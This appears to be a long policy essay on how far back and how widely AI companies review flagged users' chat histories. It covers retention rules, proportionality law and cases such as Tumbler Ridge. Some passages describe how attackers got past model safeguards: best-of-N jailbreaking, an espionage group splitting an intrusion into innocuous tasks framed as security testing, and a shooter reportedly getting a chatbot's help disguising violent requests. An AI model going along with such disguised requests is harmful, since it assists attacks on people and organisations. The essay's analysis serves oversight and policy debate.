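# How far back and how widely AI companies may review a flagged user's history

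## What is retrospective review, and what does proportionality demand of it?

Companies that run AI assistants, such as OpenAI with ChatGPT and Anthropic with Claude, scan conversations for signs of misuse, like a user planning violence or writing malware. Classifiers, which are programs that sort text into categories and give it a score, do most of the scanning. When the score crosses a threshold, the system raises a flag. A flag is only a suspicion, so someone still has to work out whether the message came from an attacker or a novelist, and the message alone is often not enough to tell. The natural next step is to look at what the same person typed last week or last year. Retrospective review means opening records that predate the flag in order to judge the flagged person or conduct.

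A company can review a flagged user's older conversations only if it kept them, and since nobody knows in advance who will be flagged, it has to keep everyone's. Retention, the keeping of records for a set period, therefore affects every user, mostly without their noticing, while access, the reading or searching of those records, affects few users but can be very intrusive. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2020), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, counts collection, storage, use and disclosure each as a limitation on the right to data protection. On that view, a company needs a justification for storing a year of chats even if it never opens them, and another for opening them.

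### One account, from flag to outcome

Canadian police allege that in February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people and injured about 25 in the town of Tumbler Ridge before taking her own life. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026), OpenAI had flagged and banned her account the previous June. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained to Canada's AI minister how the company had handled it. An automated system detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who decided whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to make a referral, meaning a report to the police that no court has ordered. They found a violation, and OpenAI closed the account. They did not find "credible and imminent planning", which a referral required, so OpenAI did not report her to the police. After her name became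 public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account.

The case, as O'Leary's letter describes it, does not show that reviewers should look further back. She does not say how far back the reviewers looked, and the changes she promised are to the criteria for referral and to how OpenAI spots banned users who return under a new account. She wrote that under the revised criteria, OpenAI would decide differently and refer the June 2025 account if it found it today.

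The general sequence is much the same as it was there. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes automated systems that flag activity and trained reviewers who read it together with the surrounding conversation and "any relevant patterns of behavior over time". That last phrase covers retrospective review, and the document doesn't specify how many days back reviewers may look. The reviewers may dismiss the flag, find a violation that merits a ban, or escalate the case to a more detailed investigation that applies structured risk criteria. If the conversations point to an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company notifies the police. A ban can extend to the same person's other accounts, and the user can appeal.

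For biological, chemical and cybersecurity risks, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a deeper automated review of accounts that cross a threshold, with manual review only "in certain cases". OpenAI may respond by watching the account more closely, blocking more of its requests, inviting the user to apply for vetted access, or withdrawing particular capabilities. It keeps suspension for cases of higher concern.

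The number of cases alone would push companies toward automated review. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* gives 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026, about 63,000 a day, though this includes bans for every kind of breach, including use from regions that Anthropic does not serve. In the same period, users filed 398,000 appeals and Anthropic overturned 42,000 decisions. People could hardly have read a long history for each of those bans.

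### Blocking a message is not reviewing a history

Much of the monitoring that companies describe happens while the assistant is still answering. In GPT-6 Astra, a fast classifier checks whether the content touches biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. If it does, a second model compares the response with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For riskier uses, further classifiers monitor the model's internal activity and can pause a reply partway through while another check runs. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) also describes a gentler method, which gives the model extra instructions to steer its reply away from, for instance, spam.

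None of this requires an archive, because the system only has to judge the current conversation. The case for keeping and reviewing older messages is that some misuse can't be detected from a single exchange. OpenAI, describing its GPT-5.6 models, separates the real-time blocks from systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. Anthropic gives automated influence operations as an example of conduct that may break the rules "only in aggregate". A single request for a political comment in the voice of a retired teacher would not reveal a campaign in which the same user asks for four hundred such comments, each in a different voice.

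Mistaken reviews are also much harder to find and correct than mistaken blocks. A user whose request is blocked by mistake sees that they didn't get an answer, but a mistaken review may have no effect that the user can see.

### Four choices inside "how much"

The extent of a review can vary in at least four independent ways, though arguments about how much a company may review tend to treat it as a single quantity. The look-back window is how far into the past a review may reach. Breadth is how much it may open at one time: the flagged conversation, the whole account, linked accounts, or other members of the user's organisation. Depth is how much detail the reviewer sees, from only scores and metadata (times, lengths, topics) through summaries to the full text. The fourth is who does the reviewing, which could be a program, a moderator or a specialist investigator.

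Suppose one review runs a classifier over two years of an account's history and shows a moderator a single number, while another lets the moderator read every word of yesterday's conversation. Most people would probably mind the second more, even though it covers a much shorter period. A rule that limits only how far back a review can go would wrongly restrict the first more than the second.

Depth is the least familiar of the four. Anthropic uses what it calls hierarchical summarization to watch for harmful cyber activity and for misuse of Claude's ability to operate a computer. Software condenses individual interactions into summaries, then analyses the summaries for concerns about the account as a whole. A summary gives a reviewer more detail than a score and less than a transcript. It can still be more intrusive than the transcript, because a stranger may learn more, and faster, from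 one line saying that the user asked about a drinking problem and a custody hearing than from an afternoon of reading the raw text.

European regulators already break down the intrusiveness of a measure in much the same way. Under the EDPS guide, an assessor looks at the measure's scope (how many people), extent (what type of data, for how long) and intensity (whether it allows precise conclusions about private lives). These correspond roughly to breadth, window and depth. The guide has no separate heading for who looks at the data. But EDPS's *Guidance for co-legislators on key elements of legislative proposals* (2025), advice to EU lawmakers, lists the number of people with access and the person's unawareness of the processing among the factors the EU's Court of Justice has used to find an intrusion serious. The more serious the intrusion, the more detailed the rules and safeguards have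 to be.

### The four-step test

Courts in much of the world use a test called proportionality to decide whether an intrusion goes too far. Grimm (2007), in *Proportionality in Canadian and German Constitutional Jurisprudence*, traces it to German administrative courts of the late nineteenth century, chiefly the Prussian one. The law often gave the police wide discretion or regulated them vaguely, so the courts required them to have a lawful purpose and to use a measure that was suited to it and no harsher than necessary. In some cases the courts also weighed the intrusion against the goal. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court has applied the test to laws that limit fundamental rights since the late 1950s. From there it spread to most European countries with judicial review, the European Court of Human Rights and the EU's Court of Justice. A moderator with a flag and access to a user's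 full history is in a similar position to those police officers, with a good reason to act but only a vague rule to follow.

*Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism* (Stone Sweet and Mathews, 2008) sets out the full test as legitimacy, suitability, necessity and balancing. The main European courts normally leave out legitimacy, and Grimm treats it as a preliminary, which is why some lawyers speak of three steps. Suppose a user asks an assistant when a particular courthouse is busiest and when its guards change shift, and the classifier raises a flag. The account holds a year of chats, and a reviewer is about to open them all.

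Legitimacy requires a purpose that the constitution allows. Preventing an attack on a courthouse plainly qualifies, and Grimm notes that hardly any law fails this step. The step is still useful because it makes the reviewer name the purpose. Preventing violence would not cover a chat from March about undeclared income, whereas "checking the account" would cover every chat in the user's history.

Suitability requires that the measure can help achieve its aim, and German judges accept even a slight contribution. Grimm's example of an unsuitable measure is a hunting law that made falconers pass a shooting test, although they do not hunt with guns. The nearest equivalent in a chat archive might be a hijacked account. The owner's conversations from last winter could help show that someone else has taken over, but they would not reveal why the intruder is interested in the courthouse.

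A reviewer with a year of chats first runs into trouble at the necessity test, where a judge asks whether some less restrictive means would achieve the same goal. The flagged conversation might be enough, for example if the user had pasted in a chapter of a thriller forty messages earlier. A month of chats might also be enough, or a program could search the older chats for the courthouse and show the reviewer only the hits. Grimm observes that milder means are usually easy to think of, but that it is difficult to know whether they would work as well. This is especially hard for a reviewer, because nobody can tell that the older eleven months are irrelevant without opening them. One answer is staged review, in which the reviewer opens a few chats and opens more only if the first ones give a reason to.

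The necessity test, however, rules out an intrusion only when something milder would work equally well, and a reviewer can nearly always say that more history would add a little more certainty. Applied strictly, then, it might never limit how far back a review goes, so the limit has to come from balancing. At this step the judge accepts that the measure helps and that nothing milder would help as much, and asks whether the gain justifies the intrusion on the right. For the courthouse question, the harm would be grave but unlikely, and the proper comparison is between what the extra eleven months would add to the reviewer's judgement and what they would expose. If one such flag in a hundred were genuine, opening the full year every time would expose a year of history for ninety-nine harmless people for each real plotter. That might still be right for mass murder, but it would be very hard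 to defend for spam.

Grimm reports that in Germany the vast majority of laws that fail the proportionality test fail at balancing, whereas in Canada most fail at necessity. Balancing also attracts the most criticism. Stone Sweet and Mathews describe two opposite complaints, that judges may "balance rights away" and that the test makes judges the masters of policy, and they stress that the procedure alone does not produce outcomes. A company that borrows the test inherits this weakness and adds another. A constitutional court weighs the state's interest against the citizen's as an outsider, but a company's moderation team weighs the company's own interests, including its fear of being the firm that missed a shooter, against the privacy of a user who does not know this is happening. Whether European or American rights law binds a private company is a separate matter, but the test is useful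 even where no court would impose it, because it requires the reviewer to give reasons in a fixed order.

### The American question

The United States is the partial exception in Stone Sweet and Mathews's account. Its Supreme Court often balances interests, and its "strict scrutiny" of some laws includes a least-restrictive-means test, but it has never adopted proportionality as a general doctrine. American judges assess searches under the Fourth Amendment, which binds the government. They ask whether a search is reasonable and whether a warrant is particular, meaning that it specifies what the police may search and seize.

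Particularity limits searches most when they begin with no suspect. Stanford CIS (2025), from the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford's law school, criticises "reverse warrants" as inherently overbroad because they ask a company for everyone who was near a place at a certain time or everyone who typed a certain query. Review after a flag meets this standard better, since it starts from one account and a reason to suspect it, but less so if the reviewer opens everything in the account, because a year of chats on every subject is far from a particular description. An American judge would tend to ask what the reviewer is looking for, while a European judge would tend to ask whether a narrower review would be enough.

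### How private is a chat?

Under either approach, a great deal depends on how much a chat history reveals. The usual comparison is with call records, which show who called whom, when, and for how long, but leave the reader to infer the rest. Chat users have often written out the rest, including their reasons. A panel at a 2026 privacy conference, summarised in Perkins Coie's *Old Doctrines, New Terrain*, compared chats with the phone-location records that the US Supreme Court protected in 2018. The panelists said chats are arguably more sensitive, because people share their innermost thoughts on illness, philosophy and love in them. They added that the record goes back as far as the provider has kept it.

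Christakis (2026) argues in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* that people write to chatbots in a way they once reserved for a doctor or a diary, yet the law treats the conversation as an ordinary record. He adds that memory features, which carry details from one chat into the next, turn separate transcripts into a long-term profile. He also calls the material hard to interpret. Unlike call records, chat histories contain a lot of fiction, along with text pasted from other people and questions asked on a friend's behalf. A reviewer will learn more from a year of chats than from a year of call records, but will also have more chances to misinterpret what they read.

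The opposite view is that the user chose to tell a company. Under the American third-party doctrine, people who hand information to a business generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The argument has force here because users type their messages deliberately, whereas a phone gives off its location without the owner doing anything. The company is also a party to the conversation, and OpenAI discloses in *Transparency & content moderation* that it monitors activity with automated tools and human review. The Perkins Coie panelists replied that assistants are becoming as indispensable as phones, so using them is less of a free choice than it seems. The panelists argued only one side, and they conceded that a court might disagree where a user connects third-party plug-ins that also receive the data.

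The voluntary-disclosure argument is strongest for retention and weaker for access. Someone who types a question to a company can hardly complain that the company received it, but that doesn't mean they agreed to let a stranger read a year of their questions because of one of them. Similarly, telling a doctor something doesn't license everyone at the clinic to read the file. How much a user agreed to depends a good deal on what the company disclosed beforehand, and a general notice of human review does not specify how far back the reviewer may go.

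## How much history do AI companies keep, and who may read it after a flag?

How far back a reviewer can look depends first on which records the company still has. OpenAI and Anthropic keep almost nothing for some business customers, but for some other users they keep everything the person has typed since opening the account. Most individual users are close to the second case, usually without having chosen it.

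### What the companies hold before a flag

When someone deletes a ChatGPT conversation, it disappears from their account immediately, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days unless it has legal or security reasons to keep it. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives the same 30-day period for Claude's personal plans. Conversations that the user doesn't delete have no expiry date at either company, so someone who joined ChatGPT in early 2023 and never cleared their history has almost four years of chats that a reviewer could find.

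The exception for legal reasons can be wide. A court order in OpenAI's dispute with The New York Times overrode the company's deletion schedule, and the users affected had no say in it.

Businesses often reach the models through an API, which lets their own software send prompts and receive answers. AI companies keep records of this use for a much shorter time. OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, responses and classifier output, for up to 30 days. Anthropic automatically deletes API customers' messages within 30 days, according to *How long do you store my organization’s data?* Someone who talks to a bank chatbot built on one of these APIs will normally leave a month of text with the AI company, while their own subscription may leave years of it.

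Some API features store more because they can't work otherwise. OpenAI's service for saving ongoing conversations keeps them until the customer deletes them, and keeps the abuse monitoring records just as long. Anthropic's business chat products also keep conversations until someone deletes them. The longest default is for sessions that employees run on their own machines with tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists a default of six years for the transcripts available through its Compliance API, which serves the customer organisation's own record-keeping. The organisation can change that period, which is three times as long as Anthropic may keep the text of a flagged conversation.

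Zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement for approved business customers, is at the other extreme. In *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026), OpenAI promises these customers not to keep their prompts or responses after processing a request. OpenAI also offers a less strict option, Modified Abuse Monitoring, which keeps customers' content out of the abuse logs but lets them use features that store data. Customers who take either option accept responsibility for policing their own users.

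Zero data retention (ZDR) agreements have exceptions at both companies. OpenAI scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps suspected matches for manual review, regardless of the customer's agreement. Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers under its ZDR agreements, so it might know that an account had triggered forty alerts in a month without being able to read most of what the customer had sent.

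### What a flag does to storage

A flag gives a reviewer a reason to look at stored chats, and it also changes what is stored. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat as violating its usage policy, Anthropic may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years and the classification scores for up to seven. The same periods apply to business customers, even those with zero data retention (ZDR), whose chats Anthropic otherwise promises not to store. According to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, the company may also use flagged consumer chats to improve its safety models.

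Suppose a novelist drafts a scene with Claude on 1 March 2026 in which a character poisons a reservoir, and deletes the chat the next day. If the scene isn't flagged, the text is gone from Anthropic's systems by early April. If a classifier flags it, Anthropic could keep the text until about March 2028 and the classifier's score until about March 2033. Under Anthropic's published policy, the flag triggers this longer retention without a person having to confirm it, and Anthropic publishes no shorter period for chats that a reviewer later clears.

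Companies have decent reasons to keep flagged material longer. Otherwise, a user planning harm could delete the evidence. Companies also need the record for appeals, since without the offending message they could hardly tell a banned user whether the ban was a mistake. But these reasons are strongest for confirmed violations and open cases. Once a reviewer has decided that a message about a reservoir was for a novel, it's hard to see what keeping it for another twenty-two months would achieve, except perhaps helping to correct the classifier.

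The seven-year period for scores is harder to assess. Anthropic presumably allows itself to keep scores longer because they reveal far less than transcripts. But a score may be kept for up to five years after its transcript is deleted. During that time, a reviewer who finds a high score for violent content cannot check whether the classifier was right, and the user cannot rebut it.

OpenAI doesn't specify how long it keeps flagged content. It may hold API logs beyond 30 days when the law requires it, or when this is reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm. That need could last anywhere from a week to a decade. Anthropic specifies two years, but it also reserves the right, "in all cases", to keep chats as necessary to combat violations of its policy, so users can't assume their chats will be deleted by then.

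Storing flagged chats longer than other chats skews later reviews. After a few flags, an API customer's record would contain the last 30 days of traffic plus every flagged exchange from the past two years, without the ordinary traffic around the older exchanges. A reviewer would see mostly suspicious exchanges, and a security firm that asks about malware all day would look much worse than it would in its full history.

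### Who may open the records

OpenAI says its reviewers have limited access to flagged ChatGPT conversations, inside secure systems and under confidentiality rules. It also says in its consumer guidance that it may send selected portions of content to outside service providers for annotation and safety purposes, under confidentiality and security obligations.

For business customers the rules are more precise. OpenAI reserves the right to tell a particular customer, in writing and in advance, that it may no longer use certain models under ZDR or Modified Abuse Monitoring. What follows depends on which of two regimes OpenAI applies:

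- Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the customer's content in encrypted logs, and no person reads it unless the law requires it. Automated systems do the checking.
- Under Safety Retention, OpenAI may keep content that its classifiers flag, and its staff may read it. OpenAI can impose this only where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity", and the rest of the customer's content stays as it was.

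Safety Retention is the closest thing in either company's rules to a published limit on how widely a company may review a user's history. It applies to a named customer, for a stated reason, and covers only flagged content. It also works forwards, since a customer under ZDR has almost no stored history to review. The notice requirement protects an honest company whose employee or client is misusing the model, but if the company itself is the attacker, the notice warns it to move elsewhere. OpenAI owes the notice only to the customer, so the people using that customer's product, who may number in the thousands, might never learn of it.

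### The June 2026 rule for Anthropic's most capable models

Until 9 June 2026, a business with a zero data retention (ZDR) agreement could use any of Anthropic's generally available models under that agreement. That day, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to approved partners. Prompts and outputs for both would be kept for 30 days on every platform that offered them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* applies the same rule to later models of similar ability. The rule made no difference to personal subscribers, because Anthropic already kept their chats.

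The research firm Forrester told clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that using the new models voided a negotiated zero-retention agreement for that traffic, with no opt-out. It also noted that the 30 days line up with a White House executive order on sharing new models with the government before release, and suggested that safety monitoring and "potential government visibility" were now closely connected. The match is weak evidence of a connection, because the order concerns access to models, and the 30 days are explained well enough by the ordinary period for API records at both companies.

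Anthropic justifies the rule by pointing to misuse that no single exchange reveals. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one gets through. Others are state-sponsored espionage and data extortion, where each step can look like routine technical work. In September, Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* added another reason. Some misuse involves credentials stolen from business customers, and it is hard to spot without a record of the account's normal use.

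These are good reasons to keep more than one request at a time, but weaker reasons to keep data for 30 days in particular. A best-of-N attack may be over within hours, while an espionage campaign could easily last more than a month. Anthropic writes of storing data for "a meaningful period of time" but gives no figures on how many attacks it would miss with seven days of data, or catch with ninety. A judge applying the necessity test would want that comparison.

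By default, no Anthropic employee can read the retained conversations. Only a small set of approved reviewers may do so, through a controlled process and in specific circumstances, such as when an automated system flags something. A tamper-proof log records every access. Eligible organisations can add their own encryption keys and receive audit logs of access.

Anthropic has loosened the wording since June, however. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models*, the first version of the rule, allowed staff to open a conversation only if a flag suggested potential *serious* harm or the customer asked in writing. The current text drops "serious" and gives a flag as an example of when review can happen, so staff may review conversations on other occasions too. In the first version, Anthropic also promised that reviewers' tools would prevent exporting, copying or downloading,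 but the current one doesn't mention such tools. Anthropic's documents also differ on what keeps data past day 30. In June it was a safety investigation, and *Covered Models* still says so, but the current retention text requires only a flag by an automated system. Anthropic's actual practice may not have changed, but customers can hold the company to less in December than they could in June.

One limit on reviewing past requests remains. Under Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace*, an organisation with zero data retention (ZDR) can switch retention on for a single workspace, a separate compartment of its account, and leave the others unchanged. The change applies only to requests sent after the switch, so Anthropic can't use it to review requests from when it had promised the customer not to store them.

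### What has changed since September

Many customers objected to the June rule, especially in regulated industries, and Anthropic says it worked on an alternative with more than 100 of them. Banks and law firms handle material that only certain people may lawfully see, such as privileged legal documents and non-public financial information, so they wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own staff. On 1 September Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the records in their own cloud storage while Anthropic's software checks them. Until that was ready, eligible customers could use the Fable models with ZDR, which gave them an opt-out twelve weeks after the rule began.

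Anthropic has since extended the 30-day rule to Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it released on 9 November. The interim exemption also covers Fable 5.2 in customers' internal business applications, though Anthropic may withdraw it, including in response to misuse. The safeguards system entered public beta in late November, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026).

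Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI, unlike Anthropic, was keeping ZDR available while it tested a comparable system, called Private Safety Processing, with early customers. By late November OpenAI listed Private Safety Processing among its standard data controls, with extra technical requirements for the customer. OpenAI's reason for wanting the system was much the same as Anthropic's.

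Companies with lawyers and large contracts have obtained shorter storage, their own reviewers, or both. People on personal plans have no such options. They can delete their chats, which are then removed within 30 days unless the AI company keeps them because of a flag, a court order or a security reason.

### Google, Microsoft and Amazon as hosts

Customers can also use Claude through cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and the service they choose determines which company holds the records. Anthropic classifies these services by which company is the data processor, the company that handles data on the customer's behalf. Anthropic is the processor for Microsoft's Foundry, and Amazon is the processor for Bedrock. Google Cloud offers two versions, one run by Anthropic and one by Google, and the company that runs each version is its processor.

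The 30-day rule for covered models applies on every platform, but on Bedrock and Google's equivalent the retained data stays inside the cloud provider's environment, and customers have to consult the provider's rules on access. A Microsoft customer with zero data retention (ZDR) needs a separate Azure subscription to use the covered models. If two hospitals sent the same prompt to the same model, one through Anthropic's own API and the other through Bedrock, and both prompts were flagged, Anthropic would decide who reads the first and Amazon would decide who reads the second. This split also limits how widely a reviewer can search in practice, because a reviewer following a suspect from Bedrock to Anthropic's API would have to ask another company for the records.

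### The rules side by side

The table covers OpenAI and Anthropic as of late 2026. The last row applies to business customers under the standard terms for covered models, without the interim exemption.

| Service | Default retention | After a flag | Who may read | Control over access | What the user or customer learns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, personal plans | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Longer for legal or security reasons, with no fixed maximum | Trained reviewers; some content goes to outside providers | Limited access inside secure systems | A ban, with a right of appeal |
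| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days for most uses; none under ZDR | Longer if reasonably necessary to prevent harm, with no fixed maximum | OpenAI staff; under Safety Retention, only flagged content | No access log mentioned in the retention rules | Written notice to the customer before Safety Retention starts |
| Claude, personal plans | Until the user deletes, then up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7 | Not set out in the retention rules | Not set out in the retention rules | The periods, in advance; no promise to report a flag |
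| Claude API | Up to 30 days; none under ZDR | Text up to 2 years, scores up to 7, with the 2 years applying even under ZDR | Not set out in the retention rules | Not set out in the retention rules | The periods, in advance; no promise to report a flag |
| Claude covered models, business customers | 30 days | Longer, up to 2 years | A small set of approved reviewers | Tamper-proof log of every access | Audit logs, for eligible organisations |

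### What the rules leave open

None of these rules limits how far back a review may go, so in practice the limit is how long the company keeps the records. This works tolerably for API customers, whose unflagged records are deleted after a month. But if a personal account holds four years of undeleted chats, a single flag could in principle lead to a review of all of them.

Linked accounts are an even larger gap. OpenAI may ban a user's other accounts, and Anthropic treats comparing traffic across accounts as necessary for detection. Both practices require deciding which accounts belong together, but neither company publishes how it decides. A shared payment card would be fairly strong evidence, while a shared internet address would be weak because everyone in a student residence may have the same one. The rules also don't limit what a reviewer may read in the second account after the company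 links it, even though checking that the same person owns it requires far less access than reading its contents.

Business accounts make the problem worse. A company that builds a tutoring app on an API may serve fifty thousand students through one customer account. If one of them asks how to make a pipe bomb, "the account" could mean that student's messages or every student's. Safety Retention limits the scope to flagged content, but the ordinary abuse logs have no similar published rule.

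A company might object that publishing its limits would help attackers spread out their requests to stay beyond the window. This is a serious objection to publishing detection thresholds, but a less convincing one to publishing how far back a reviewer may read. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish 30-day periods that a patient attacker could plan around, and OpenAI could announce that no one will read back more than a year without a senior colleague's approval while revealing very little to attackers. Both companies may well have internal limits of this sort, but users cannot see them.

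## What can reviewers learn from older conversations that the flagged one does not show?

An old conversation is worth opening only if it can change what the reviewer does about the flag. It might reveal a harmful project split into harmless-looking requests, help show that one actor runs several accounts, or clear a person whose message looked worse than it was. Real examples or good reasons support each of these possibilities, but how often they happen is much harder to establish because nearly all the evidence comes from the companies. The best-known failure, the Tumbler Ridge shooting, also had little to do with how far back anyone looked.

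### Harm spread over many requests

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in Claude Code and uncovered an espionage operation, which it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group and labelled GTG-1002. The group targeted about 30 organisations, and some of the break-ins succeeded. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) lists large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies among the targets.

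According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the operators gave Claude small technical jobs that each looked legitimate, and passed the work off as security testing. A reviewer who saw only one of those jobs would have had little reason to worry. Anthropic eventually detected the operation because the activity persisted, then spent ten days working out its extent, banning accounts as it identified them.

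This case is a good example of misuse that is visible only when many requests are viewed together, but it is weaker evidence for any particular look-back window. The trigger was a burst of sustained activity, which a system that keeps only a few days of history might also have caught. Anthropic has not published how many accounts the group used or how old the oldest useful record was.

Planned violence can also build up slowly. Mother Jones (2026), an American magazine, describes the chats of the man accused of killing two people and injuring six at Florida State University in April 2025. Three minutes before the shooting began, he asked ChatGPT how to take the safety off a shotgun, a question any new hunter might ask. His earlier conversations included suicidal thoughts and questions about what happens in court to school shooters and when the student union was busiest. Together, these messages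 are alarming. But nobody could have opened that history, understood it and called the police in three minutes, so a review would have had to start from an earlier message to come in time.

A boy in Finland who stabbed three girls at his school in May 2025 had spent nearly four months using ChatGPT to prepare, making hundreds of queries on subjects such as mass killings and how to hide evidence. A reviewer limited to the last 30 days of conversations would have seen only about a quarter of that period, although a month of such queries would probably have been enough to act on.

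Weak signals from older conversations can add up to stronger evidence, up to a point. Suppose that a certain question about scanning networks is twice as common among people planning a break-in as among other users. One such question is almost worthless as evidence, but if ten were independent of each other, the full set would be about a thousand times (2^10) as common among the attackers. They are not independent, though, because someone who tests companies' defences for a living may ask all ten in one morning. A long history of such questions therefore separates an attacker from the general public very well but from a security professional rather badly, and a reviewer resolving a hacking flag usually needs to tell the attacker from the professional. More questions of the same kind won't help much with that, but a different kind of record might, such as an old conversation in which the user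 drafted a contract with the company whose network they are now testing.

The companies have published very little that compares detection on single messages with detection across conversations. The closest figures come from OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), which describes a feature called safety summaries. A specially trained model writes short factual notes about earlier conversations that bear on a serious risk, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time so that ChatGPT can consult them later. In OpenAI's tests spanning several conversations, the rate of safe responses improved by 52% in cases of harm to others and 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm.

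These are sizeable gains, but they measure how well ChatGPT replies, and a better reply is not the same thing as finding a dangerous user. OpenAI also gives no starting rates. An improvement of 52% could mean going from 20% safe replies to about 30%, or from 60% to about 91%. And the company wrote the test conversations to imitate high-risk cases, so they say nothing about ordinary ones that merely look risky. (OpenAI did test everyday chats separately and found that quality held up.)

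The more interesting result for retrospective review may be that such short notes helped at all. If a few sentences capture most of what matters in an old conversation, a reviewer may not need the transcript. In more than 4,000 evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, so they nearly always concerned the right subject but sometimes had a detail wrong. Such errors are tolerable when a note adjusts a chatbot's tone, but much less so when a reviewer is deciding whether to call the police about a gun.

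### Several accounts, one actor

A ban stops only the banned account. A threat-assessment specialist told Mother Jones that people often work around bans and carry on. In one recent case, a person got around a ban, used a chatbot to produce threatening material quickly, and sent it to victims from at least ten email addresses.

Old records help reviewers recognize a banned user who returns, because a new account has no history of its own. If a company bans an account on Friday and someone opens a new one on Monday to resume the same half-finished project, reviewers can see the connection by checking the banned account's records. This doesn't require a large archive, since the company only has to keep the records of people it has already caught, and both OpenAI and Anthropic allow themselves to keep flagged material longer than the rest.

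To find accounts that the same actor was already running before the flag, the company has to compare the flagged account with the stored activity of people it has no reason to suspect. For example, an influence campaign might have thirty accounts, of which the classifier has caught one. Storing everyone's data helps most in this kind of search, but a mistake also does the most damage here, because a wrong link exposes someone who never set off a flag.

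However, a program can check whether two accounts sent the same unusual passage without showing a person anything else from either account. This makes the case for linking accounts much stronger than the case for letting reviewers browse them.

### Clearing people

Older conversations can clear a flagged user of suspicion, which is the only one of the three gains that benefits the user. OpenAI gives this as a reason for having people review flags in context, since automated systems may detect a worrying signal without capturing the intent behind it.

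A classifier might reasonably flag a user who asks how pickpockets choose their victims on a railway platform. If earlier chats show that the user spent last week drafting a safety leaflet for tourists, a reviewer can quickly see why they asked, and the user never has to appeal against a ban. A company that refused on principle to open anything but the flagged message would protect this user's privacy, but it would also treat them as a thief.

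It is unknown how many people are cleared because reviewers read their older conversations. Successful appeals show that Anthropic makes mistakes that a second look can correct, but the company's totals don't show how many of the users who won appeals would have been cleared at the start by an older conversation.

A user could also fake an innocent context. The Tumbler Ridge shooter reportedly got advice from ChatGPT on making violent requests look harmless. Reviewers should therefore give limited weight to a harmless explanation in the same conversation as the flagged request. Older conversations are harder to fake, because few people would spend weeks writing tourist leaflets just to make one question about pickpockets look innocent. This is a reasonable argument for letting reviewers search fairly far back for reasons to drop a case, but they should stop reading once they find one. They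 also shouldn't treat a lack of exonerating chats as a sign of guilt, since most people have never written anything that would explain their oddest question.

### What the threat reports leave out

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports, which describe misuse they have found and stopped. These reports have grown quickly. *Countering misuse of AI*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, covers 37 numbered groups. The reports document a lot of misuse, but they include only successes. Judging whether reviews are proportionate also requires knowing how often they succeed.

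Suppose that Anthropic's investigators opened 400 account histories in order to find those 37 groups. Roughly one search in eleven would have been fruitful, which most people would call a careful operation. If they opened 400,000, the rate would be about one in eleven thousand. The published report would read the same in both cases. Neither company publishes how many histories its reviewers open or how many contain nothing of interest, and without the fruitless reviews nobody outside can tell a precise search from a trawl. (How many of the flags themselves are false is a separate problem.)

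The reports also don't compare longer reviews with shorter ones. An investigator may well have read six months of chats before identifying a group, but six months may not have been necessary. The companies could test this on closed cases by giving a second team only the last seven days of each account, then thirty, then ninety, and recording how much history the team needed to reach the right answer. The test would require no new data about anyone. If long retention does help, the results would also be a much better argument for it than another list of malicious users.

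A third gap is the accounts that the companies can't easily see. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT through business plans, whose terms largely block OpenAI's access to their conversations. One industry source told Mother Jones that this was "often just a total blind spot". The published cases therefore come disproportionately from the places where the companies look, so they aren't a reliable guide to where the danger is.

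Cases that companies miss become public outside their threat reports. The Wall Street Journal reported OpenAI's June 2025 decision on the Tumbler Ridge account after the shooting, and OpenAI then confirmed it. OpenAI had not disclosed the decision in a threat report, and most later information has come from journalists and lawsuits.

### The Tumbler Ridge record

Owen and Hayes told Canadian ministers in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act* that OpenAI's automated systems flagged the shooter's conversations several times in June 2025. She had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. A group of staff debated whether to alert the police. According to Mother Jones, company leaders decided that the case fell short of the threshold for referral, so OpenAI only banned the account.

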